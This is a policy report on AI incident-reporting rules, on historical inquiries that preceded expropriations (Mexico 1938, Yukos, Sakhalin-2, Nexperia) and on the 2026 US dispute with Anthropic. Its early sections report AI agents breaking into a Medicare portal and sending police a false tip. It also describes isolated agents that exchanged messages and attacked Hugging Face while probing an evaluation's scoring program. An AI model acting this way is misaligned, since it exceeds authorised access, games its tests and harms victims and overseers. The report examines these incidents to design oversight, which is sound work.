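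The federal guidance published on October 16 is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines near misses as well as control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency. These definitions are broader than California's and would make a good basis for a statute. Sending reports to an intelligence agency is harder to defend after UNSCOM, unless the agency sees only what it needs to protect computer networks.

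In November the Force changed its approach. It urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage companies to report them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The aim is sensible, but a request to agencies doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. The federal government also generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so companies would need to know that protection for a report made this year won't expire next year. Such legal uncertainty favours companies on good terms with the White House, because they can expect the promise to hold.

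### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the time between breach and notice at 84 days.

The table applies each rule to the breach as if the rule had been in force at the time. Each deadline is a range because OpenAI learned of the breach at some point in August.

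| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline | Who would have received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not, without death, injury or dangerous deception | August 16 to September 15 | California |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason | August 4 to September 3 | New York |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | August 6 to September 5 | The EU AI Office |
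| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, as a loss of control | Only a bill, so none | The US government |
| The Force's October demand | Probably | "Immediately", with no legal force | The US government |
| Federal guidance of October | Probably, as a control incident | Voluntary | Affected parties and federal agencies |

OpenAI's notice came after the New York and European deadlines, whichever day in August it learned of the incident. It met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI found out on or after August 26. But none of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, although the voluntary guidance recommends coordinating with the affected party. A good statute would give the developer, say, 72 hours to notify the owner of any system its agent entered, whether or not the incident was serious enough to report to a regulator.

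Faster reporting would not have removed most of the delay either, because between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. A model Anthropic was testing sent police in Philadelphia a false tip on July 18, and TechRadar reports that the company did not notice for 72 days. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The "should have known" standard in the FAA's penalty waiver would remove that incentive, as long as the law also required developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

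Each design would have handled the Medicare breach differently. An enforcer could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests and hand over its logs, but OpenAI would have had reason to first dispute whether the incident was reportable. With immediate publication, Australians would have learned what had happened to their files, perhaps before their government had secured the portal. A safety body could have warned other developers in August that agents under test were reaching government websites. Anthropic might then have checked its own records, found the visa application from May, and perhaps prevented some of the August applications.

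### Outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other.

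OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and METR took no payment, as usual. On August 26, 44 days after the attack ended, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. A short incident form would not have produced these findings, which give other developers reason to watch for communication between agents as well as attempts to cheat.

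Like the NTSB, METR had no power to punish and published its conclusions. But OpenAI, unlike an airline dealing with the NTSB, could have refused to admit the investigators, and it controlled how long they stayed and what they saw. GovAI considers that these voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It recommends compulsory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on what data developers must preserve. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a permanent investigation agency. Until one exists, a law could let a public body appoint METR or a similar group and require the developer to admit it. This would need public funding, because a country cannot rely on donations to pay for an investigation each time an agent escapes.

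### Signs that someone is bending the system

Narrow definitions are the easiest sign of industry capture to find. California's threshold, for example, excluded an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. Developers can also exploit exceptions. The federal guidance does not count actions directed by an adversary as control incidents, so a company with little evidence could still blame a malicious prompt. GovAI recommends that developers reliably trace which agent did what, which would help investigators check such claims.

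Late or missing notices matter too, especially if victims and journalists keep revealing incidents before developers do. A security company executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by four developers between July and October, and believes the true number exceeds 80. He has services to sell, which may bias his estimate, but regulators could settle the question by publishing their own count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists published records of specific incidents as one test of a national reporting system. If a reporting channel has published nothing, it may have received no reports, or its staff may have ignored them.

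Political misuse is more likely to show after a report arrives. Reports about one company might leak while similar reports about its rivals stay secret. Officials might also pursue some companies harder than others for similar incidents. The Force warned companies about delayed notification after Anthropic came forward. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, so an even-handed Force should ask Google the same questions.

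A third sign is the appearance of a report in an unrelated dispute, such as a merger review or an argument over a government contract. Reports already have a route into such disputes, because the Justice Department's AI task force deals directly with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the task force also includes the FBI. A prosecutor may have every right to see evidence of a crime, but a developer reporting an honest mistake cannot know who else will read the report.

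### Use limitation and its exceptions

A rule that limits incident reports to safety purposes should also cover evidence derived from them. Otherwise an official could read an admission in a report, request the documents it mentions and claim never to have relied on the report. An agency that learned of the incident elsewhere could still bring a case, but it would have to prove where its evidence came from. A log of everyone who opened the report would help a court check this and make leaks easier to trace.

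Officials should still be able to use an incident report to make safety decisions about the model involved. The regulator must be able to order a repair, and a hospital agency should be able to stop buying a model that has just broken into a hospital's computer systems. The rule would forbid officials from using the report to punish the company's executives for their politics or to gain leverage in a tax case. Victims should keep their right to compensation. Aviation law offers a good precedent, since it keeps investigators' opinions on the cause of an accident out of damages suits but allows the facts to be used.

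Protection should end if a company lies in its report, leaves out important facts it knows, destroys logs or misses the deadline without a good reason. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which shield companies that report early and candidly. A pilot could test whether such conditions encourage honesty or only lead to more legal disputes.

The exception for crime should apply only where there is evidence that a person knowingly broke the law, for example by directing an AI agent to attack or by covering up the attack afterwards. Aviation can exclude all crimes from protection because pilots' mistakes are rarely criminal. But it is a crime for a person to intentionally enter a computer without permission, so a prosecutor could describe almost any escape by an AI agent as a suspected offence. A judge should decide whether an exception applies, not the agency holding the report, because officials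 who could remove the protection by alleging concealment could use that power against companies that caused them trouble.

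## Inquiries that preceded expropriation or a forced change of control: four cases

An official who wants control of a company can begin with the tools of an honest regulator, such as an audit, an inspection or a demand for records. In Mexico in 1938, in Russia twice between 2003 and 2007, and in the Netherlands since 2025, owners lost control of a company after such an inquiry. Some of these cases were expropriations, in which a state takes property openly or through measures that destroy the owner's control or the property's value. Every inquiry found a real fault or gave good reason to suspect one, so checking the accusation is not enough to tell an honest inquiry from a pretext.

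### Mexico: a wage inquiry before the oil expropriation

Foreign companies produced nearly all of Mexico's oil in the 1930s, although the 1917 constitution had made the oil in the ground national property. The largest was El Águila, which Royal Dutch Shell controlled. In May 1937 the oil workers' union went on strike over pay, then asked the federal labour board to treat the strike as an "economic conflict". For such conflicts, the 1931 labour law required the board to appoint experts to find out what the employers could afford.

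The board chose two deputy ministers and Jesús Silva Herzog, an economist who advised the government. In August they delivered a report of about 2,700 pages, concluding that the companies could pay their workers another 26 million pesos a year and that El Águila had hidden profits by selling oil to an affiliate abroad for less than the market price. The board adopted the figure in December, and the Supreme Court rejected the companies' appeal on March 1, 1938. When the companies still refused to comply, President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them on March 18 under a 1936 law. Their fields and refineries went to Petróleos Mexicanos (Pemex), a new state company.

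The companies disputed the experts' profit figures and said the award would cost them far more than 26 million pesos. No neutral accountant settled the question, and all three experts had ties to a government that sympathised with the union. But in the last hours before the expropriation, the companies offered to pay the 26 million, which suggests they could afford it.

The evidence that the government used the inquiry to prepare the expropriation is mixed. Congress had passed the expropriation law months before the strike, and Cárdenas wrote in his diary on March 9, 1938, that Mexico had a great opportunity to free itself from the companies' pressure. He also turned down their late offer. But in November 1937, after the experts had reported, the government agreed with El Águila to develop the large Poza Rica oilfield, which suggests it was not then planning to seize the company. Historians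 such as Lorenzo Meyer and Alan Knight generally hold that Cárdenas did not plan the expropriation from the start, and that the companies' defiance turned a wage dispute into a test of whether Mexican courts could bind foreign investors.

The dates fit this second view better. The companies could have kept their property by paying an award that the country's highest court had upheld. Yet the diary shows that officials can begin an inquiry for its stated purpose and later use it to take property, once they notice that it has made this possible.

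Mexico openly acknowledged that it had expropriated the companies and accepted that it owed compensation. Its Supreme Court upheld the expropriation in 1939. In 1942 experts appointed by the Mexican and American governments valued the American companies' property at about $24 million, far less than the companies had claimed. El Águila settled for $81 million in 1947. Neither sum includes interest.

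### Yukos: a real tax scheme and a ruined company

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company in 2002, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, supported opposition parties. The company reduced its taxes by selling oil cheaply to trading companies registered in Russian regions with low tax rates. These companies resold the oil at the market price, and much of the profit was therefore taxed at the lower rates. The government had created the regional tax breaks to bring real business to poorer areas, but many of the trading companies had little more than a registered address there.

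According to *The Yukos Cases* (Dederer, 2015), a field audit by Russia's Tax Ministry found nothing wrong with Yukos's tax arrangement. A few months later, the tax authorities began to treat it as an abuse. The ministry reversed its position abruptly, in the same period that prosecutors began to pursue the company's owners and managers. The clean audit does not prove that the arrangement was lawful, since auditors can miss a violation.

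The ministry then reassessed five tax years:

| Tax year | Date of the demand | Tax, interest and fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | April 2004 | About $3.5 billion |
| 2001 | September 2004 | About $4.1 billion |
| 2002 | November 2004 | About $6.8 billion |
| 2003 | December 2004 | About $6.1 billion |
| 2004 | 2006 | About $3.9 billion |

The demands came to about $24 billion. More than half was value added tax on exported oil and the related interest and fines, even though oil exports normally carried a zero rate. The ministry taxed Yukos as the real exporter but refused it the zero rate because the trading companies had filed the paperwork in their own names.

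Yukos had two days to pay the first demand. A court froze many of its assets before that deadline, and bailiffs later froze its bank accounts. The freezes made it much harder for the company to sell property to pay the bill. Yukos proposed several settlements, including an offer to hand over shares in another oil company, Sibneft, but the authorities accepted none of them. They also charged a flat 7% enforcement fee, which came to more than €1.16 billion.

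On December 19, 2004, the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that produced most of Yukos's oil, for $9.37 billion. The banks Dresdner and JP Morgan had valued it at $15.7 billion to $22 billion, so the price was 43% to 60% of those valuations. The only bidder was Baikal Finance Group, a company set up shortly before the auction. Within days, the state-owned oil company Rosneft bought Baikal, thereby acquiring Yuganskneftegaz.

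A group of foreign banks began bankruptcy proceedings against Yukos in 2006. Rosneft and Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, acquired most of its remaining assets, and Yukos ceased to exist in November 2007. The company's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, withdrew its past audits, and international arbitrators later concluded that the Russian authorities had pressed the firm to find grounds for doing so. An audit regime therefore has to protect auditors from the state as well as from their clients.

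### Why a court and a tribunal disagreed

Yukos itself complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2011. The court accepted Russia's case on the tax scheme. It thought that a company with professional advisers should have expected the authorities to object to letter-box companies, and that the Russian courts' findings were "neither arbitrary nor manifestly unreasonable". But it found that Russia had broken the European Convention on Human Rights in the way it punished Yukos and collected the debt:

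- The penalties for 2000 were unlawful because a three-year time limit had passed. Russia's Constitutional Court created an exception to the limit in July 2005, more than a year after the demand. Part of the 2001 penalties fell too, because the ministry had treated Yukos as a repeat offender.
- Yukos did not get a fair trial. Its lawyers had four days to study a file of about 43,000 pages.
- The enforcement was out of proportion. The authorities auctioned the subsidiary that Yukos most needed to survive, without seriously considering milder options, charged a fee unrelated to their costs and moved too fast.

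The court rejected the claims that Russia had carried out a disguised expropriation or acted for an improper purpose. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay almost €2 billion.

In the same month an arbitral tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to three companies that together held 70.5% of Yukos's shares. The companies had brought their claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. The arbitrators found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. In a passage quoted in IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*, they wrote that Russian courts had helped to imprison "a man who gave signs of becoming a political competitor".

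Part of the disagreement comes from the different questions the court and the tribunal had to answer. The European court mainly asked whether Russia had struck a fair balance between collecting taxes and respecting property, and it gives states wide discretion over tax. The tribunal asked whether Russia's measures together had the same effect as an expropriation. If they did, it also had to ask whether Russia had met the treaty's conditions, which include a public purpose, due process and compensation. The treaty also excludes most tax measures, but the arbitrators read this exclusion as covering only taxation in good faith, so they had to decide whether Russia had really been collecting taxes.

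The standard of proof also differed. In a judgment on Khodorkovsky's own complaint a few months earlier, the European court had required "incontrovertible and direct proof" of an improper purpose, which a government with such a purpose is unlikely to leave behind. The arbitrators were willing to infer the purpose from the pattern of events. They reasoned that if Russia had wanted the money, it would have discussed the settlement offers.

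The arbitrators also had more evidence than the European court. The court works mostly from written submissions and held one hearing on the substance of the case. It gave little weight to public comments about Russia's motives. The tribunal received statements from 22 witnesses and heard most of them in person. The shareholders called former Yukos managers and a former economic adviser to the Russian president, while Russia called only outside experts. Dederer thinks this gave the arbitrators a one-sided view of the facts. That is a fair concern, but Russia could have called the officials who made the decisions, and its failure to do so made the shareholders' account easier to believe.

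The decisions therefore conflict less than they appear to. A court can find that an improper purpose was not proven to a very high standard without finding that the purpose was proper. The arbitrators' conclusion seems more likely on the evidence they had, because an honest tax collector has no obvious reason to freeze a debtor's assets, ignore its offers and then sell its best subsidiary at a discount.

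Some of the tribunal's legal reasoning is weaker than its account of the facts. Dederer objects that the tribunal held Russia responsible for Rosneft's purchase based largely on one press statement by the president, and that it used the same failures of due process to show both that an expropriation had happened and that it was unlawful.

The size of the award also depends heavily on the valuation date. The tribunal put the shareholders' loss at $21.988 billion on the day of the auction and $66.694 billion in June 2014, and held that victims of an unlawful expropriation may choose the higher figure. It then deducted 25% because the company's tax abuses had contributed to its downfall, which left $50.02 billion. With the earlier date, the same deduction would have left about $16.5 billion.

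### The award on pretext, and the Dutch courts

In a smaller case, *Quasar de Valores v. Russia* (2012), a group of Spanish investment funds that had held Yukos securities asked arbitrators to decide whether the tax debt was a pretext for taking the company. The arbitrators found that it was, and that the aim had been to transfer Yukos's assets to Rosneft. They awarded only about $2 million because the funds' holdings were small. IISD notes that the tribunal in The Hague cited this award and another, *RosInvestCo*, as having reached similar conclusions.

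A Swedish appeal court held in 2016 that the *Quasar* tribunal had lacked jurisdiction because the treaty between Spain and the Soviet Union allowed arbitration only over compensation. The ruling did not reverse the arbitrators' findings about Russia's motives, but it left the award with no legal force. A company can therefore convince a tribunal that a state's stated reasons were a pretext and still lose because the treaty is too narrow.

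The $50 billion awards took longer to settle. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set them aside, and in 2016 the district court in The Hague did so because Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. An appeal court reinstated the awards in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected most of Russia's objections in 2021, but asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to consider an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Amsterdam court dismissed the allegation in 2024. The Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal on October 17, 2025, more than twenty years after the auction. By then, interest had raised the debt above $65 billion. Russia has not paid, so the shareholders must look for Russian state property abroad that local courts will let them seize.

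### Sakhalin-2: real damage and a state-controlled buyer

Sakhalin-2 is an oil and gas project off Russia's Pacific coast. In 2006 Shell owned 55% of it, and the Japanese companies Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned the rest. Their contract let them recover their costs before Russia received most of its share of the profits. Shell doubled its cost estimate to about $20 billion in 2005, so Russia faced a long wait for its money. This gave Russia a reasonable commercial grievance, but not an environmental one.

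In 2006 Russia's environmental inspectorate examined the pipelines the project was laying across Sakhalin island. Inspectors reported soil erosion, illegal tree felling and damage to rivers where salmon spawn. Much of this was true, and local environmental groups had complained about it for years. In September the natural resources ministry moved to withdraw the project's 2003 environmental approval, and an official at the inspectorate spoke of claims worth tens of billions of dollars.

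In December Gazprom agreed to buy half of the project plus one share for $7.45 billion, and each foreign owner gave up half its stake. The condition of the rivers had not changed when President Vladimir Putin announced that officials and the investors had broadly agreed on how to deal with the environmental problems.

Gazprom and Shell had been discussing a stake for Gazprom since 2005, so the sale might have happened without the inspections, though probably on better terms for Shell. The price valued the whole project at about $14.9 billion, less than the $20 billion it would cost to build, but construction was not finished and Gazprom would have to pay its share of the remaining costs. No court considered whether the inspections were a pretext, because the owners accepted the payment and stayed on as minority partners. Suing would have put the rest of their investment at risk.

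The pressure eased quickly once ownership changed, which is the strongest evidence that pollution was a pretext. If it had been the main concern, the inspectors should have been as strict with the new owner as with the old one.

### Nexperia: a disputed case in a democracy

Nexperia, in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that European carmakers need in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive. The United States had put Wingtech on a list of companies it considers a threat to national security. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes minutes of a June 2025 meeting at which American officials told Dutch officials that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced".

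On September 30 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that he did so because Nexperia's chief executive had been improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, which could leave Europe short of chips in an emergency. According to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*, the order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year.

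Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law applies. It is meant for war, the threat of war or related extraordinary circumstances, and the ministry described its order as a precaution. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* concludes that the order appears to stretch the traditional meaning of those terms.

The timing of the order raises a different doubt, that the ministry may have acted to satisfy the American government. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the order came one day after it became clear that new American export restrictions would apply to Nexperia. But the restrictions also gave Zhang a stronger reason to move technology to China, so the timing is also consistent with the stated reason.

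#### The company court

The day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to open an inquiry. According to the law firm CMS, they alleged that Zhang was favouring affiliated Chinese companies at Nexperia's expense, and the court granted the first interim measures the same day. It suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

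This procedure is legally separate from the government's order, since the directors started it and judges decided it. The government calls the two completely separate, but the minister told the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, that the state had joined the case as an interested party to explain the order and the public interests at stake. The judges therefore heard from the government while deciding who should run the company.

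The minister suspended his order on November 19, 2025, after talks with China, which had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that Nexperia must still tell the minister about transfers of knowledge and production equipment between its sites. The suspension did not affect the court's measures, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

On February 11, 2026, the court ordered a full investigation. According to de Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation, departed from agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. These were grounds for an investigation, and the court can make a finding of mismanagement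 only after its investigators report. The judges said the minister's order had played no role in their decision.

#### Whether it is an expropriation

The court denies that it has expropriated anyone. The shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, Yuching Holding, which has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. In international investment law, however, control matters as well as title. Wolters Kluwer cites cases in which a state's interference in management could amount to indirect expropriation if it substantially deprived the investor of its rights. According to that analysis, a successful claim is doubtful because the minister had not yet blocked any decision when he issued his order. But the analysis predates the court's ruling of February 2026, and a loss of control lasting years would be a stronger basis for a claim than an unused power to block decisions.

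Wingtech says it will seek more than $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). In August 2026 a court in Dongguan, China, froze 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) of Nexperia's assets for three years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) also reports that Nexperia's Chinese factories stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025, and that Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57% of Wingtech's assets, most of which are in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech cannot enter. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion and accuses it of building a rival supply chain in China.

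The most serious dispute is now about a sale. Wingtech told the Shanghai Stock Exchange on November 4, 2026, that the court-appointed managers wanted it to keep the Chinese business while outside investors took control of the rest. *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Wingtech called this an expropriation driven by discrimination against Chinese investors. The managers reply that Wingtech has misrepresented confidential talks and that they have not decided to reduce its stake.

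On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the managers may look for long-term solutions. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they will now ask investors about a majority or minority stake. The court also found that Wingtech had abused the law by trying to weaken the managers through lawsuits in China. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims there and not to obstruct the search for investors. Wingtech says violations could cost it up to €300 million, and it intends to appeal.

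Nexperia differs from Yukos in important ways. The original complaint came from directors who knew the company, judges have given reasons for their decisions, and no Dutch state company has acquired anything. But the justification for denying Wingtech control has widened from Zhang's conduct to include the managers' argument that returning control would endanger the company because of export controls in several countries. A new chief executive could resolve the concerns about Zhang's conduct but not those about export controls, because nothing Wingtech does at Nexperia will change American export law.

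A sale would settle much of the argument about pretext. If the managers sell control despite Wingtech's objection, at a low price or to a buyer the government favours, the expropriation claim will look much stronger. If Wingtech receives a fair price after an open sale, or regains control under safeguards, the measures will look more like a harsh rescue.

### How the EU closed a failing bank overnight

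A rapid seizure that leaves the owners with nothing can be lawful. On June 6, 2017, the European Central Bank concluded that Spain's Banco Popular was failing or likely to fail, because depositors were withdrawing money faster than the bank could replace it. By the next morning the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with large failing banks, had wiped out the shareholders and some bondholders and sold the bank to its competitor Santander for €1.

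The agency could do this only if a bank was failing, no private solution was likely to prevent the failure in time, and the public interest required action. It also needed other institutions to agree. The central bank decided that Popular was failing, and the European Commission endorsed the agency's plan. Popular's board had told the central bank that day that it expected the bank to fail, after weeks of looking for a buyer.

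Shareholders and creditors are entitled to compensation if they lose more in a resolution than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. The accounting firm Deloitte later compared the two outcomes for the agency, which decided in 2020 that it owed no compensation. Former investors objected that Deloitte had also valued the bank before the sale and was in effect checking its own work. The EU's General Court rejected that complaint and, in separate cases, upheld the resolution.

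Banco Popular had only one bidder, as Yuganskneftegaz did, and its owners lost everything. The case looks different because a law written years earlier set out the conditions and the order of losses, and because the buyer was a private bank that took on Popular's liabilities.

The procedure would be harder to apply to a frontier developer. Officials can count the money leaving a bank, but experts may disagree about whether a model is out of control. An emergency power to take over a data centre would therefore need a trigger that outsiders could verify, such as an agent that is still attacking other systems after an order to stop it.

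### Warning signs

Five signs recur in these cases, though none appears clearly in all of them. The table includes Banco Popular to show which signs can also appear in a lawful taking.

| Sign | Mexico | Yukos | Sakhalin-2 | Nexperia | Banco Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Not clear: the wage award covered the main foreign companies | Alleged but not established | Likely: pressure eased after Gazprom bought in | Alleged by Wingtech | Possible: Italy used public money for two failing banks weeks later |
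| Shifting charges | No | Yes: a clean audit, then five demands | To some extent: estimates of the damage kept growing | To some extent: from the chief executive's conduct to foreign export controls | No |
| Refusal of cure | Only at the last moment | Yes | Officials accepted a solution when control changed hands | Disputed | No: the bank had time to look for a buyer |
| Penalty beyond the harm | Yes: loss of the whole business for defying a wage award | Yes | Threatened | Too early to say | Total loss, but probably no worse than insolvency |
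| Beneficiary close to the state | Yes, openly | Yes | Yes | None so far | No |

Officials' refusal to let a company fix a fault is probably the most useful sign of misuse. It appears early and is hard to explain innocently, since officials who want a fault repaired should welcome an offer to repair it. Suppose an inspector finds that a frontier developer has left its model weights poorly protected, and an independent team confirms a month later that the developer has fixed the problem. If officials keep the data centre closed, the original fault no longer explains the closure. A company can make false promises to gain time, so a refusal should count as a sign only if the offer was credible or someone had verified the repair.

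A beneficiary close to the state is stronger evidence, but it often appears only after the assets have been transferred. A list of shareholders may also fail to reveal who benefits. A government that obtained a copy of a developer's model, or priority use of its chips, would gain much of the company's value without owning a share. This sign is of limited use in a case like Mexico's, because a state that openly nationalises an industry is itself the beneficiary and needs no pretext.

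The size of a penalty is easier to judge by comparing it with the least severe measure that would have worked, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it criticised Russia for auctioning Yuganskneftegaz first. Comparing the penalty with the company's wealth is less informative, because even a proportionate fine on a frontier developer could run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Charges can change innocently when investigators find new facts. A change is more suspicious when an old charge disappears just as the company answers it, or when officials reinterpret conduct they had already examined and approved. An auditor's earlier report is useful here because it records what the authority knew and when. A clean audit should not exempt a developer from a second inquiry, but the authority should be able to say what the audit missed.

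The Yukos case shows that unequal treatment can be hard to prove. The European court rejected the company's discrimination claim because Yukos had not shown that any other company was in a similar position. The arbitrators thought that Russia might have discriminated but did not decide the point. Rivals' tax files are confidential, as the incident reports of other AI developers would be, so an accused developer would need a judge or inspector general to compare the cases on its behalf.

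### The bias in studying known abuses

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often inquiries are pretexts, because they were chosen for their outcome. A fair test would also include inquiries that showed the same signs but ended in a reasonable fine, a repair or no action. Historians and arbitrators rarely examine those inquiries.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 serious inquiries are pretexts, and a particular warning sign appears in 80% of pretexts and 10% of honest inquiries. The sign would then appear in 8 pretexts and 99 honest inquiries, so an inquiry that showed it would have only about a 7% chance of being a pretext. Two such signs, if independent, would raise the chance to about 39%, and three to about 84%. Real signs are not independent, because an official in a hurry to contain a danger may impose a heavy penalty and refuse delay for the same honest reason. Additional signs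 would therefore raise the chance more slowly than these figures suggest.

The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it misses concessions that officials obtain through private threats. A company that quietly changes its policy or sells a stake after a telephone call leaves no auction or award to study and would not appear in any list of expropriations. Sakhalin-2 is close to this, since its owners settled before anyone tested the charges, and we know about it only because the inspections were so public.

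Better evidence would come from a register of every compulsory inquiry into a frontier developer, including those that officials closed without action. It could record each inquiry's original charge, later changes to that charge, offers to repair the fault, the penalty, and any transfer of assets or access. Some entries would have to stay confidential for a time. After several years, researchers could see how often each sign appears when nothing improper has happened, which they cannot learn from famous seizures.

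## United States action against Anthropic in 2026 and proposals for state ownership

In 2026 the American government declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and then used export controls against two of its models. Both measures show how officials can use safety and security powers against a developer, and how courts respond when the developer sues, although neither measure was an audit or an inspection.

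### The dispute over military uses of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

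In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the demand did not single out Anthropic.

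On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable, but he gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

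Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. Officials could reply that they valued Claude and objected only to the restrictions, and that either measure would have dealt with those. That reply makes sense if the dispute was about contract terms, but much less if officials feared sabotage, because forcing a hostile supplier to keep supplying would hardly make it safer.

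Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

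### Two statutes and a four-page memo

Hegseth made formal determinations on March 3 under two statutes with similar purposes but different wording. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the definitions on which the outcomes of the two court cases later depended.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
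| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

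Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it asked for an approval role in operations, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Michael is now building the Super Intelligence Force's incident reporting system.

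Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander has good reason not to want to call a supplier during an attack, and this is the most persuasive part of the government's case. But it is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

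The government was slow to give its reasons. According to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), the company received notice of the section 4713 decision on March 4 but did not get the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it had sued. Michael was also still negotiating on March 4, two days after the date on his memo, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

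### The San Francisco court finds retaliation

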